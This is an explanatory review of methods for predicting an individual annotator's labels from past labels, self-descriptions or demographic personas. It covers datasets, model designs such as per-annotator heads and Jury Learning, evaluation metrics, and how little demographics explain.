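# Predicting an individual annotator's judgments from past labels, self-descriptions or demographic categories

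## What is being predicted, and from what information about the annotator?

Software that filters abusive comments and training that steers chatbots away from unsafe answers both depend on people, called annotators or raters, who read pieces of text and give each one a label or a rating. A model then learns to reproduce their answers. Several annotators usually judge the same text, and they often disagree on questions such as whether a joke is offensive. The conventional procedure keeps one answer per text, normally the majority's, and discards the rest. A more recent approach, called perspectivism, keeps every label and records who gave it. Researchers can use this data to train a model for the narrower task of predicting the label that one particular person gave.

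Let x stand for an item, such as a comment or an email, a for an annotator, and y for the label that a gave to x. A majority-label model predicts one answer from x. An annotator model estimates p(y | x, a), the probability of each possible label given the item and the annotator. The correct prediction is the label that the annotator actually gave. If Annotator 72 rated a comment 4 out of 5, the correct prediction for Annotator 72 is 4, even if everyone else chose 1. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) calls this task "individualized" classification. LeWiDi-2025, a public competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), scored it separately from the related task of predicting what share of annotators will choose each label. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) points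 out that researchers can add up individual predictions to get those shares. They cannot recover individual labels from the shares, which leave out who chose what.

For a long time researchers treated such disagreement as error, and some built statistical models that estimate each annotator's reliability in order to recover one true label. Several findings suggest that not all disagreement is error. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, credits Aroyo and Welty with the argument that disagreement often comes from real ambiguity in the items, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski with evidence that it persists as researchers collect more ratings. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, collected five toxicity ratings for each of 107,620 online comments and found some disagreement on 85% of them,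 though they had deliberately oversampled borderline cases. Some disagreement is still error. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, distinguish between the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and momentary noise from causes such as tiredness or distraction. A model of an individual has to learn the stable tendencies, because the noise is unpredictable.

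### What a model can receive about the annotator

Researchers have to replace *a* in the formula with some description of the annotator, because a model can't take a person as input. The simplest option is to leave the description out and give the model only the text, in which case the best it can do is predict the spread of labels across all annotators. Information about the annotator counts as useful only if adding it improves predictions over this text-only baseline.

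A second option is to supply demographic categories. Orlikowski and colleagues list the annotator's race, age group, gender and education in a line before the text, for instance "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree". A description built only from these categories is called a demographic persona.

Researchers can also give the model an annotator ID, an arbitrary code such as "unique identifier 72". The code carries no information about the annotator until training, when the model processes many texts alongside the code and the labels Annotator 72 gave them, and adjusts its weights to associate the code with that pattern of labelling. Some models store the pattern as an annotator embedding, a vector of numbers learned from the labels. The ID therefore represents the annotator's past labels, and it is uninformative if the training data included none of them.

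A researcher can also put part of an annotator's label history, meaning the items they have already labelled and the labels they gave, in a language model's prompt before the new item. These in-context examples leave the model's weights unchanged, whereas using an annotator ID requires fine-tuning, which is further training on data for the task.

The last kind of input is free text, either a self-description or a value profile. In a self-description, people write about their own lives, attitudes or values, and they can include facts that no set of labels would reveal. A value profile is a short text about a person's values that a language model writes from that person's past labels; Sorensen and colleagues obtained phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language". Its only information about the person comes from those labels, although the summary may be easier for a model to use than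 the raw list.

### An invented example

Suppose two women, Ruth and Dana, rate five comments for offensiveness from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). Both are white college graduates aged 40 to 44. The women, comments and ratings are invented.

| Comment | Ruth | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A joke between friends, full of swear words | 1 | 4 |
| 2. A complaint about a late train, with swearing | 2 | 4 |
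| 3. A polite claim that women cannot drive | 4 | 2 |
| 4. A calm remark that immigrants are lazy | 5 | 2 |
| 5. A user calls another user an idiot | 3 | 3 |

Both women average 3, so neither is stricter overall. But Dana objects to swearing, while Ruth objects to stereotypes, even politely worded ones.

A model given a demographic persona receives identical input for Ruth and Dana, so it must assign the same probabilities to both. If it samples from those probabilities, its answers may vary between runs, but the variation is unrelated to which woman it is predicting. On each of the first four comments, any single prediction is wrong for at least one of them. For comment 1, a prediction of 1 is correct for Ruth but three points off for Dana, and a prediction of 2 or 3 is wrong for both. Better training cannot remove this limit, because the difference between Ruth and Dana is within-group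 variance, which the demographic categories cannot explain.

If the model now receives each woman's labels for comments 1 to 3, its inputs for the two women differ, so its predictions for comment 4 can differ too. Ruth gave low ratings to swearing and a high one to a stereotype, and Dana did the opposite. A model that recognises comment 4 as another stereotype can therefore predict a high rating for Ruth and a low one for Dana. It may still fail, because three labels are little evidence and the model has to identify which features of the comments matter. An ID would also distinguish the women if the training data included their labels.

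### New items and new annotators

Whether a method appears to work depends heavily on what the researchers held back for testing. In an instance split, the test texts are new, but the model has trained on other labels from the same annotators. An annotator split tests the model on people whose labels were not used in training. Orlikowski and colleagues use both, and in their annotator split the same text may appear in training and testing with different people's labels.

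An instance split might train on Ruth's and Dana's labels for comments 1 to 3 and test on their labels for comments 4 and 5. Dana's ID would help here, since the model could have learned to associate it with high ratings for swearing. An annotator split might train on Ruth and a few hundred other people and test on Dana, whose ID would not be in the training data. A method based on IDs can therefore do very well on new items labeled by known people but no better than the text-only baseline on new people.

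Demographic categories could in principle help predict the labels of new annotators, because the model has trained on others who share their age or gender. If the model has learned a real relation between the categories and the labels, it should therefore improve on the baseline in an annotator split as well as an instance split. If it improves only in the instance split, there is reason to suspect that it used the categories in another way, such as to identify an annotator whose combination of age, race, gender and education is unique in the data.

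A model can use a person's labels to make predictions without having trained on them. Sorensen and colleagues put half of the annotators in the training set and half in the test set. They then randomly divided each person's ratings into two parts, with at least two ratings in each. They used one part as in-context examples or as material for a value profile, and the other for scoring. This is an annotator split because the test annotators played no part in training, but the model still gets some of their labels when it makes predictions. The phrase "unseen annotator" covers both these annotators and people who have labelled nothing at all, whose judgments are harder to predict.

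### Scoring the predictions

The simplest measure is the error rate, the share of individual labels that a model gets wrong. It suits unordered categories, such as ironic and not ironic. On a rating scale, it counts all errors equally, so predicting 4 when the annotator chose 5 counts the same as predicting 1.

Normalised absolute distance accounts for the size of each error. It is the average gap between predicted and true labels, divided by the range of the scale (4 on a scale from 1 to 5). Leonardelli and colleagues also multiply it by 100. This measure can rank models differently from error rate. Suppose one model predicts 3 for every comment in the table, for both women, and another predicts Ruth's ratings for both. The first gets eight of the ten labels wrong (an error rate of 80%) and the second gets four wrong (40%). But each model's gaps add up to ten points, so both have a normalised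 absolute distance of 25. No model that relies on the women's shared persona can score below 25 on these ten labels.

Macro-average F1 addresses a different problem, which is that some ratings are much more common than others. For each label, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it predicts that label) with recall (what share of the true cases it finds), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The macro-average is the plain mean over all labels, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. If 80 of 100 comments have a true rating of 1 and the rest are spread over 2 to 5, a model that always answers 1 has an error rate of only 20%, but its macro-average F1 is about 0.18 because it scores zero on the other four ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues use this measure for their main comparisons. Like the error rate, it ignores the order of the ratings.

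Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions, usually the predicted and actual spread of ratings for one text. It is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting the amount of probability moved multiplied by the number of points it moves. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) explains the choice of this measure with a survey question whose answers run from "A great deal" to "Not at all". If every person answers "A great deal", a model that puts all its probability on "A fair amount" is closer than one that puts it all on "Not at all", but the two are equally wrong under common alternatives such as total variation. Wasserstein distance ignores who gave which rating, so a model that predicted 4 for Ruth and 1 for Dana on the first comment, the reverse of their actual ratings, would have a distance of zero.

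Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the label the annotator gave, averaged over the test labels. A confident mistake adds a lot to the loss, and a fifty-fifty prediction adds a moderate amount. Sorensen and colleagues use log loss to compare inputs. They train one model that gets only the text and another that also gets something about the annotator, and the drop in loss on unseen labels is the usable information in that input. With Ruth and Dana as the only annotators, the best model without any information about them would give probability one half to each woman's rating on comments 1 to 4 and would be certain about comment 5. With logarithms to base 2, that is an average loss of 0.8 bits. The persona is the same for both women, so it leaves the loss at 0.8 bits and contains no usable information. An input that determined every rating would contain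 0.8 bits of usable information.

No model can score perfectly on any of these measures if people do not repeat their own answers reliably. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found that models do better on annotators who tend to agree with others, across a large collection of datasets with ordered ratings. A respectable average can therefore also mislead, because it may come largely from people whose answers a majority label would have predicted anyway.

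### Four datasets that recur

Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people in the United States each rate the toxicity of 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan on a five-point scale. They also recorded each person's demographic details and personal experience of online harassment.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether chatbot conversations were unsafe in various ways, answering yes, no or unsure. The conversations were with human testers who had set out to provoke the chatbot. In DICES-350, 123 annotators in the United States each judged all 350 conversations, and 104 annotators remained after quality checks. In DICES-990, 173 annotators in the United States and India each judged a portion of the 990 conversations.

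*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset whose annotators come from samples that match the US population by sex, age and race. In the two parts relevant here, 262 people rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments and 506 rated the politeness of emails. Each person rated about 50 items on a scale from 1 to 5.

OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Santurkar and colleagues took from 15 Pew Research Center polls, along with individual respondents' answers and demographic details, including political affiliation. The respondents state their own opinions instead of labelling texts, but each answer is still linked to a person and an item, as in annotation data.

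The number of labels per person in these datasets ranges from 20 in the toxicity ratings to 350 in DICES-350, so an annotator's ID gives a model far more to learn from in DICES-350. Orlikowski and colleagues use DICES-350, whereas Sorensen and colleagues use another version, DICES-990, and reduce its five-point toxicity scale to two labels, so their scores are not directly comparable.

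## How does a model learn a particular annotator from past labels?

Researchers have put the numbers that a model learns about each annotator in different places, and most of the designs date from 2021 to 2023. They share a skeleton. A pretrained text encoder, usually BERT (a language model that Google released in 2018), turns each item into a text vector, which has 768 numbers in the common version. A further component, f, combines this with the numbers stored for the annotator and produces a score for each possible label:

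score = f(text vector, annotator vector)

Everyone's labels train the text encoder and f. In the plainest version, only Dana's labels train Dana's vector.

### One output head per annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) compared three ways of modelling annotators separately. Its main dataset was the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 social-media posts that 18 people labelled as hate speech or not. Each person labelled about 4,800 posts on average, and most posts had labels from about three people.

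The "ensemble" model fine-tunes a separate copy of BERT for each annotator, using only that person's labels. The "multi-label" model has one BERT and one output layer that produces 18 numbers, one per annotator. The "multi-task" model also has one BERT, but gives each annotator a separate final layer, called a head. The loss for each post excludes the heads of annotators who did not label it, so each post updates about three heads and the shared BERT.

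The separate heads predicted individual labels best, with an F1 of 63.2 against 60.9 for the ensemble and 60.7 for the multi-label model. Training them on 80% of the data took 22 minutes, compared with 158 for the ensemble and about 20 for an ordinary model trained on majority labels. The majority vote of the heads' predictions also matched the true majority label better than the ordinary model did (59.5 against 57.3). But Davani and colleagues give no score for the ordinary model on individual labels, so we can't tell from these results how much identifying the annotator improved the predictions.

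### One training step, with numbers

A head multiplies each number in the text vector by a weight, then sums the results and a constant. The weights form an annotator vector, and f is the dot product of the two vectors. A version with two numbers is enough to show how training works.

Take Ruth and Dana from the invented example. Let the text vector record how much swearing a comment contains and how strongly it states a stereotype. Comment 1, the joke full of swear words, is (1, 0). Comment 2, the complaint about the train, is (0.8, 0). Comments 3 and 4, the two stereotypes, are both (0, 1). The predicted rating is

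score = 3 + (annotator vector · text vector)

Both women start at (0, 0), so the model predicts 3 for everything. Let the loss be half the squared error, and let the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, be 0.5. Gradient descent then changes the annotator's vector by

0.5 × (true rating − predicted rating) × text vector

Dana rated comment 1 a 4, so the error is +1 and her vector moves to (0.5, 0). Ruth rated it a 1, so the error is −2 and her vector moves to (−1, 0). These updates also change the model's predictions for comment 2, although training has not yet used either woman's label for it. The model now predicts 3.4 for Dana, who gave it a 4, and 2.2 for Ruth, who gave it a 2. A step on comment 3 then changes the second number in each vector.

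| | Dana | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After one step on comment 1 | (0.5, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| After one step on comment 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0.5) |
| Prediction for comment 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Actual rating of comment 4 | 2 | 5 |

The predictions for comment 4 are still too close to 3, but each has moved in the right direction, and more training steps on more labels would move them further.

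In real training, each label also adjusts the encoder that produces the text vectors, which are fixed in the example. Someone also decided in advance that swearing and stereotypes matter in the example, whereas the numbers in a real model's text vectors start with no such meaning. If many annotators disagree about swearing, the encoder can lower its loss by making swearing easy to detect from the text vector. Dana's few labels then only have to place her along a dimension that other people's labels created.

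### Adding the annotator vector to the text

A model can store a vector for each annotator and send every prediction through the same classifier, instead of giving each annotator a separate head. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) present AART, a model that adds the annotator vector to the text vector and passes the sum to one shared classification layer.

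Its training loss has three terms. The first is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong label. The second penalises long annotator vectors, which keeps the vectors of people with few labels close to zero, so the model treats those people like a generic annotator. The third, a contrastive loss, compares people who labelled the same text and moves their vectors closer together if they agreed or further apart if they disagreed.

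Addition limits what the vector can do. Mokhberian and colleagues describe the shared classifier as a single fully connected layer. If w stands for its weights, then

w · (text vector + annotator vector) = (w · text vector) + (w · annotator vector)

and the last term is the same for every text. With two labels, such as offensive and not offensive, the model must rank all texts in the same order for everybody. The annotator vector only moves the cut-off, making one person stricter and another more lenient. This cannot separate Ruth from Dana. They are equally strict overall, so the best constant is the same for both, and so are the predictions.

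AART still had a higher average F1 per annotator, the paper's main measure, than both a majority-label model and separate heads in all three datasets. This suggests that much of the difference between annotators in this kind of data comes from how strict they are in general.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, add their vector much earlier. BERT places a marker in front of each text, and the classifier reads the output at that position. Deng and colleagues add the annotator vector to the marker's input, before the text passes through any of BERT's layers. They also multiply the vector by a weight computed from both the text and the annotator:

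weight = (W₁ × average word vector) · (W₂ × annotator vector)

During training, the model learns W₁ and W₂, which are tables of numbers that all annotators share. Because the weight depends on the text, and the later layers can combine the annotator's numbers with particular words, this model could in principle learn that Dana is strict about swearing and lenient about stereotypes.

### Vectors computed from the label history

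The vectors described so far start as random numbers, which training then adjusts. A researcher can also calculate a vector directly from an annotator's past labels. Deng and colleagues do this with an "annotation embedding", which they tested both alone and alongside the learned annotator vector. The model learns one vector for each possible label, such as "positive" or "very negative", and averages the vectors of the labels that the annotator gave to other training items. It leaves out the current item because that item's label is the one it has to predict.

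This average records how often a person used each label, but not which texts they used it on. To predict Dana's rating of comment 5, the model averages the vectors for her other four ratings, which are 4, 4, 2 and 2, so her annotation vector is halfway between the vectors for 2 and 4. It would be the same if she had instead given the 2s to the swearing and the 4s to the stereotypes.

*AnnoBERT* (Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) represents each annotator with a vector that reflects the texts. It uses collaborative topic regression, a method that recommender systems use to suggest articles to readers. The method finds topics in a collection of texts and measures how much of each topic a text contains. It then gives each user one number per topic, chosen so that multiplying the user's numbers by the text's, topic by topic, and adding the results comes close to the user's rating of that text.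 In AnnoBERT the users are annotators and the ratings are their hate-speech labels. Each annotator gets ten numbers, which represent their sensitivity to ten topics. Yin and colleagues computed these numbers before training the classifier, and keeping them fixed worked about as well as letting training adjust them.

They compared this with two alternatives. One was the raw label history, a long list with 1 for each item the person called hateful, −1 for each they called not hateful, and 0 for each they didn't label. The other was a vector that started out random and was learned along with the classifier. The table gives macro-average F1 on their two datasets, Guest (Reddit posts labelled for misogyny) and Dynabench (texts that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers).

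| Source of the annotator vector | Guest (6 annotators) | Dynabench (20 annotators) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain BERT) | 66.3 | 76.0 |
| Topic regression | 69.3 | 76.2 |
| Learned from a random start | 66.4 | 64.8 |
| Raw label history | 65.7 | 39.2 |

The raw history performed worst on Dynabench, where three annotators had labelled a large share of the items. The other 17 annotators' lists were mostly zeros, so they looked alike regardless of those annotators' opinions. The vectors from topic regression did not have this problem.

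AnnoBERT is weaker evidence about individuals than its design suggests. It averages the vectors of the people who labelled an item and predicts their combined label, so its scores don't measure how well it predicts one person's labels. In Dynabench, each item has only one annotator, the person who wrote it, and the gain over plain BERT is tiny.

### Known annotators and new ones

Of these early comparisons, TID-8, a benchmark by Deng and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on individual labels. It combines eight existing datasets that keep each annotator's labels, covering hate speech, sentiment, emotion, humour and inference from one sentence to another. Three of the datasets have fewer than ten annotators. The table shows accuracy on the other five, with the smaller version of BERT as the encoder. The "known" columns cover people who also appear in the training data. The "new" columns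 cover people who don't, using a split that puts 70% of the annotators in training.

| Dataset (number of annotators) | Known: text only | Known: label average | Known: learned vector | Known: both | New: text only | New: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets (819) | 75.1 | 76.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 74.2 |
| Emotions (82) | 63.0 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Humour (1,059) | 54.3 | 56.7 | 58.2 | 53.9 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
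| Sentence inference (496) | 40.8 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 44.4 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| Sentiment (1,481) | 47.1 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 37.9 |

For known annotators, the gains in accuracy range from less than two points on offensive tweets to more than 17 on sentiment. Large histories weren't always necessary, since accuracy rose by more than three points on the inference dataset, where the average person labelled only 24 items. Most of the gain on sentiment came from the label average, which records only how often a person chose each point on the five-point scale. The learned vector did better on emotions and humour, and Deng and colleagues suggest that those judgments depend more on individual differences. Adding the annotator's ID to the text as a string usually lowered accuracy.

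The advantage disappears for annotators whose IDs the model has never seen. No version of the vectors beat the text-only model by more than 0.02 points on any of the five datasets, and on the sentiment dataset they lowered accuracy by three to seven points. Deng and colleagues fairly describe the loss on the other four as minimal.

### When each person has given about 20 labels

Davani and colleagues had 18 annotators with thousands of labels each. Crowdsourced datasets usually have hundreds or thousands of annotators who label a few dozen items at most, and separate heads work poorly on such sparse data.

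One reason is that a head that reads a 768-number text vector and outputs one score has 769 parameters, which 20 labels cannot determine. Many different settings would fit those 20 labels perfectly but predict different scores for the next item.

Learning from a small number of labels is even harder when some labels are rare. Davani and colleagues also tested their heads on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts that 82 people labelled for emotions. On average, an annotator marked only 4.0% of posts as joyful and 1.6% as fearful. If labels are independent, someone who labels 20 posts at those rates has about a 44% chance of never marking joy and a 72% chance of never marking fear. That annotator's head would then have no positive example of the emotion to learn from. Some annotators had no positive examples even in GoEmotions, where the average person labelled more than 2,000 posts, because some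 had labelled fewer than 100. With all 82 annotators, the heads did better than the majority-label model on two of six emotions. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels, the heads did better on four, though the margins were small.

Mokhberian and colleagues show the problem most clearly because they scored the same predictions in two ways. Their dataset of offensive tweets has 819 annotators with an average of 60 labels each, but a few people contributed far more than the rest. When all the labels are pooled, separate heads score an F1 of 74.2 and a majority-label model scores 72.0. When F1 is calculated for each annotator and then averaged, the heads score 61.9 and the majority-label model scores 66.8. The heads did well for prolific annotators, who dominate the pool, and poorly for everyone else. AART scored highest on both measures, with 77.4 and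 69.7. Heads did better relative to the other methods on a dataset about irony, where most people labelled close to 200 items. They had the highest pooled score, 66.8, compared with 66.2 for AART with its contrastive loss.

AART succeeds because its annotator vectors can change the prediction only in limited ways, even though each is as long as the text vector. With two possible labels and a single shared layer, an annotator's vector only shifts the cut-off between the labels. Twenty past labels are enough to estimate roughly how strict someone is. A model that also has to learn what a person is strict about must let its predictions differ between people in more ways, so it needs more labels, or a shared network that has already learned from other people which differences are common.

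Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, tested separate heads under harsher conditions. Their hate-speech data had 2,315 training annotators with about ten training labels each, and their toxicity data had 3,517 with about seven. Separate heads reached an F1 of 0.61 on hate speech and 0.54 on toxicity, compared with 0.42 and 0.49 for a model trained on majority labels. A network with one shared output did better still, at 0.73 and 0.65. It received a vector built from each person's demographic categories, and a contrastive loss adjusted those vectors according to which annotators agreed with each other. The result is evidence against separate heads, but because the network's input was demographic, it doesn't show that a vector for each individual would have done as well.

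Another remedy is to model groups instead of individuals. Davani and colleagues suggested grouping annotators who tend to agree and training one head per group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that models trained on such clusters outperform both majority-vote models and models of individual annotators, while using less computation. Pooling gives each head many more labels, but everyone in a cluster receives the same prediction. The approach therefore misses differences within a group, as a demographic persona does, although groups formed from people's labels should fit their judgments more closely than groups formed from age or race.

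### Jury Learning: from predicted individuals to a verdict

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) models individual annotators using Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, with only about 20 ratings per person. It treats the task as a recommendation problem, like predicting how a user would rate a film. This is harder than recommending films because a toxicity classifier has to work on comments that nobody has rated, while a film recommender can usually use other people's ratings of the same film.

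Their model concatenates a vector for the comment, a vector for the individual annotator, and vectors for the annotator's groups, including gender, race, age, education and political affiliation. The comment vector comes from BERTweet, a version of BERT trained on Twitter posts, and the others have 32 numbers each. The group vectors are trained on every member's labels, so they provide a starting point for someone with little data. The individual vector can then store how that person differs from their groups.

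The combined list goes into a Deep & Cross Network, a design from recommender systems. Its "cross" layers multiply features together, so the effect of an annotator's numbers can depend on the comment's content. Its other part, an ordinary neural network, picks up less regular combinations. BERT-type models soon start to memorise their training data, while vectors that begin as random numbers need more training to become useful. So Gordon and colleagues trained everything together for two passes through the data, then froze the language model and trained the rest for eight more.

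They tested the model on 5,000 new comments, with 24,545 ratings from annotators it already knew. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average error was:

| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.90 |
| Comment and groups | 0.81 |
| Comment, groups and annotator ID | 0.61 |

Adding the groups reduced the error by 0.09, and adding the ID reduced it by a further 0.20. Gordon and colleagues didn't report a version with the ID but without the groups, so we can't tell from the table whether the groups still help once the model knows the individual. The error fell most for the people whose labels the ordinary classifier predicted worst. It fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators, which shrank the gap between the two groups from 0.29 to 0.03.

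A platform still needs one decision per comment, and this is where the jury comes in. A moderator fills twelve seats by description, for instance six women and six men, or four seats for Black women when a post concerns them. The software then

1. draws real annotators from the dataset at random to fill the seats;
2. predicts how each of them would rate the comment;
3. averages the twelve predictions;
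4. repeats this with many other juries that fit the same description, and takes the median of their averages as the verdict.

The repetition also shows how much the verdict depends on which jurors were drawn. If 85% of the juries call a comment toxic, the moderator knows that 15% of equally valid juries would have let it through. The median protects the verdict against bad predictions for a few jurors, but not against an error that affects most of them. The software can also search for the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse the verdict.

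Gordon and colleagues checked the predicted verdicts against real ones by using 550 comments that ten people had rated and predicting the average of those ten ratings. The error was 0.27, versus 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. Part of the advantage comes from knowing who the ten were, since the average of such a small group depends heavily on its members. The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries and could analyse 16 of the results. These juries had nearly three times the share of non-White members in the original data, and they changed the classification of 14% of comments. That figure doesn't measure whether the new classifications were better.

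### Person vectors for language models

These systems train a classifier on top of a small text encoder. More recent work attaches a person vector to a large generative language model whose weights stay frozen. *Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) describes three such designs from 2025. USER-LLM encodes a user's past interactions, and the language model uses this encoding as it processes the prompt. Persona-Plug gives more weight to the parts of a user's history that are relevant to the current question, so the vector changes with each question. DEP encodes how a user differs from other people who engaged with similar content. This comparison would suit annotation data well, because several people usually label the same item.

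Cho and Cheong's own method gives each person a vector of 128 numbers. A small network called an adapter converts it into 24 vectors, called a soft prefix, which go in front of the prompt like words but don't correspond to actual words. During training, the language model predicts posts that the person wrote. The error passes back through the frozen model and changes only the adapter and the person's 128 numbers, much as the error on comment 1 changed Dana's two numbers. The adapter could learn a prefix that works fairly well for everyone and ignore the person's vector. To prevent this, the loss requires each person's vector to predict their posts better than somebody else's vector does.

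The design can also accommodate people who weren't in the training data. A separate encoder learns to estimate a person's 128 numbers from their posts. The model can use that estimate directly, or 60 more training steps can improve it in about 30 seconds.

Cho and Cheong tested the method on 360 new people. They asked the conditioned model interview questions, and a separate classifier guessed each person's personality from the answers. For Myers-Briggs personality types, the guesses scored 0.78 on a measure where chance is 0.5. They scored 0.64 with DEP and 0.63 with Persona-Plug, two other methods that Cho and Cheong rebuilt for the comparison. On two other datasets, which used the Big Five personality traits, at least one of those two methods did slightly better in the interviews.

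Cho and Cheong made the vectors from people's writing, not their labels, and tested whether the model's answers matched each person's personality type. A researcher could train the same kind of vector on an annotator's labels by having the frozen model predict each label instead of each post, but Cho and Cheong did not try this. They compared their vector with the simpler option of putting some of the person's posts in the prompt. On everyday questions that didn't mention personality, the vector scored 0.75 for Myers-Briggs types and the prompt scored 0.59. But the prompt contained only five posts, while the encoder that produced the starting vector could use up to 32.

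## How much does a demographic description say about one person's judgments?

A learned vector is useless for someone who has labelled nothing. A demographic persona only requires a short questionnaire, and a large language model can read it as ordinary text with no training on the annotators at all. Researchers call this zero-shot demographic prompting. For Ruth, from the invented example, a prompt might read:

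> How offensive would a white woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree find this comment? Answer from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive).

The comment follows, then the word "Rating:", and the model's next word is its prediction. Researchers often record the probability the model assigns to each possible rating instead of a single answer.

Prompts that describe an annotator's demographics to a model vary a lot in wording. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, used a third-person question that included political affiliation. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, addressed the model as if it were the annotator, listing race, gender and other details under the heading "Your Profile". *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) instructs the model to determine how the annotator is likely to label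 the text. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) combines three ways of assigning the role with three ways of introducing the demographic details, giving nine possible prompts for the same person.

Whatever the wording, the model can succeed only if it has learned from its general training text how white women in their forties with degrees tend to differ from other people in judging comments like this one. Ruth must also resemble that group.

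### Group averages and individuals

It is easy to confuse the claim that groups differ on average with the claim that group membership predicts what an individual will do. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups rate the same comment. Group A's average is 2.6 and group B's is 3.4. Within each group, the standard deviation is 1.2 points. The total variance of the ratings has two parts:

total variance = between groups + within groups = 0.4² + 1.2² = 0.16 + 1.44 = 1.60

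Membership therefore explains 0.16 / 1.60, or 10%, of the variance. This share is called R². Without knowing anyone's group, the best single prediction is 3 for everybody, and the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is √1.60, or 1.26 points. With the group known, the best prediction is the group's average, and the typical error is √1.44, or 1.20 points. In general,

error with the categories = error without them × √(1 − R²)

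When R² is 10%, the multiplier is √0.9, or about 0.95, so the error falls by only about 5%. The categories would have to explain 75% of the variance to halve the error.

The difference between the groups is fairly large. It is more than ten times its standard error, so it is almost certainly not a fluke of sampling. But if the ratings in each group followed a bell curve, a random member of the stricter group would be more lenient than a random member of the other group about 32% of the time.

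The ecological fallacy is inferring something about an individual from the average of their group. Here, it would be concluding from the averages that a particular member of group B finds the comment more offensive than a particular member of group A does. Hu and Collier credit Orlikowski and others with raising this concern about annotator models in 2023.

Demographic groups can differ on average even when the categories predict individuals badly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. Averaging the ratings of n people divides the variance from individual differences by n but leaves the group's tendency unchanged. With 25 people from each group in the example, the standard deviation of a group's average is 0.24 points, so a gap of 0.8 is easy to see.

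### How much the categories explain

Hu and Collier measured R² in ten datasets in which several people had labelled each text. Their regression predicted each label from the annotator's details, while allowing for some texts receiving higher ratings than others. The table gives some of their results, and its last column applies the formula above.

| Judgment | Information about the person | Variance explained | Fall in typical error |
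|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability (volunteers in 87 countries) | Demographics | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Irony | Demographics | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | Demographics, attitudes, media habits | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Vote in the 2012 US presidential election | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% | 47% |

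The toxicity figure is the highest of the ten, and it includes more than demographics.

These are shares of all the variance, including differences between texts, which no fact about an annotator could explain. Without those differences, the share rises from 2.9% to about 4% for offensiveness and from 10.6% to about 14% for toxicity. Even explaining 14% of the variance would reduce the typical error by only 7%.

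The regression could still understate how much the categories explain. It adds up the effects of age, gender and so on, ignoring combinations, and it gives each category the same effect on every text. Assuming the same effect is a serious limitation when a comment attacks the annotator's own group. Suppose one comment in ten concerns a certain group, and membership in that group explains 30% of the variance on those comments and none on the rest. Averaged over all comments, membership explains 3%, but a regression that assumes the same effect on every comment would find only about 0.3%.

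Wang and colleagues partly address this problem by analysing how ratings of the same text vary in DICES, POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and a third dataset, D3CODE. No single category, such as gender or race, explained more than 6.2% of this variation. Two people from the same group agreed only slightly more often than two people from different groups. The largest difference was 3.1 percentage points, and overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

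These are still averages over many texts, so they could hide a strong effect on a few. Wang and colleagues describe a Japanese annotator who found a post on a historically sensitive topic offensive when most other annotators did not. A model given the annotator's details predicted this correctly. Such cases are plausibly common in data about slurs and stereotypes, but we can't tell from one example how common they are, and a member of the targeted group may still disagree with its other members.

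Politics is the best-supported exception. Details about the person explained 72% of the variance in the 2012 vote and 66% in approval of the president's handling of the economy, but only 24% in opinions on adoption by gay couples. Even political affiliation can be a weak predictor of answers to questions that sound political. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that in the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% in confidence in banks.

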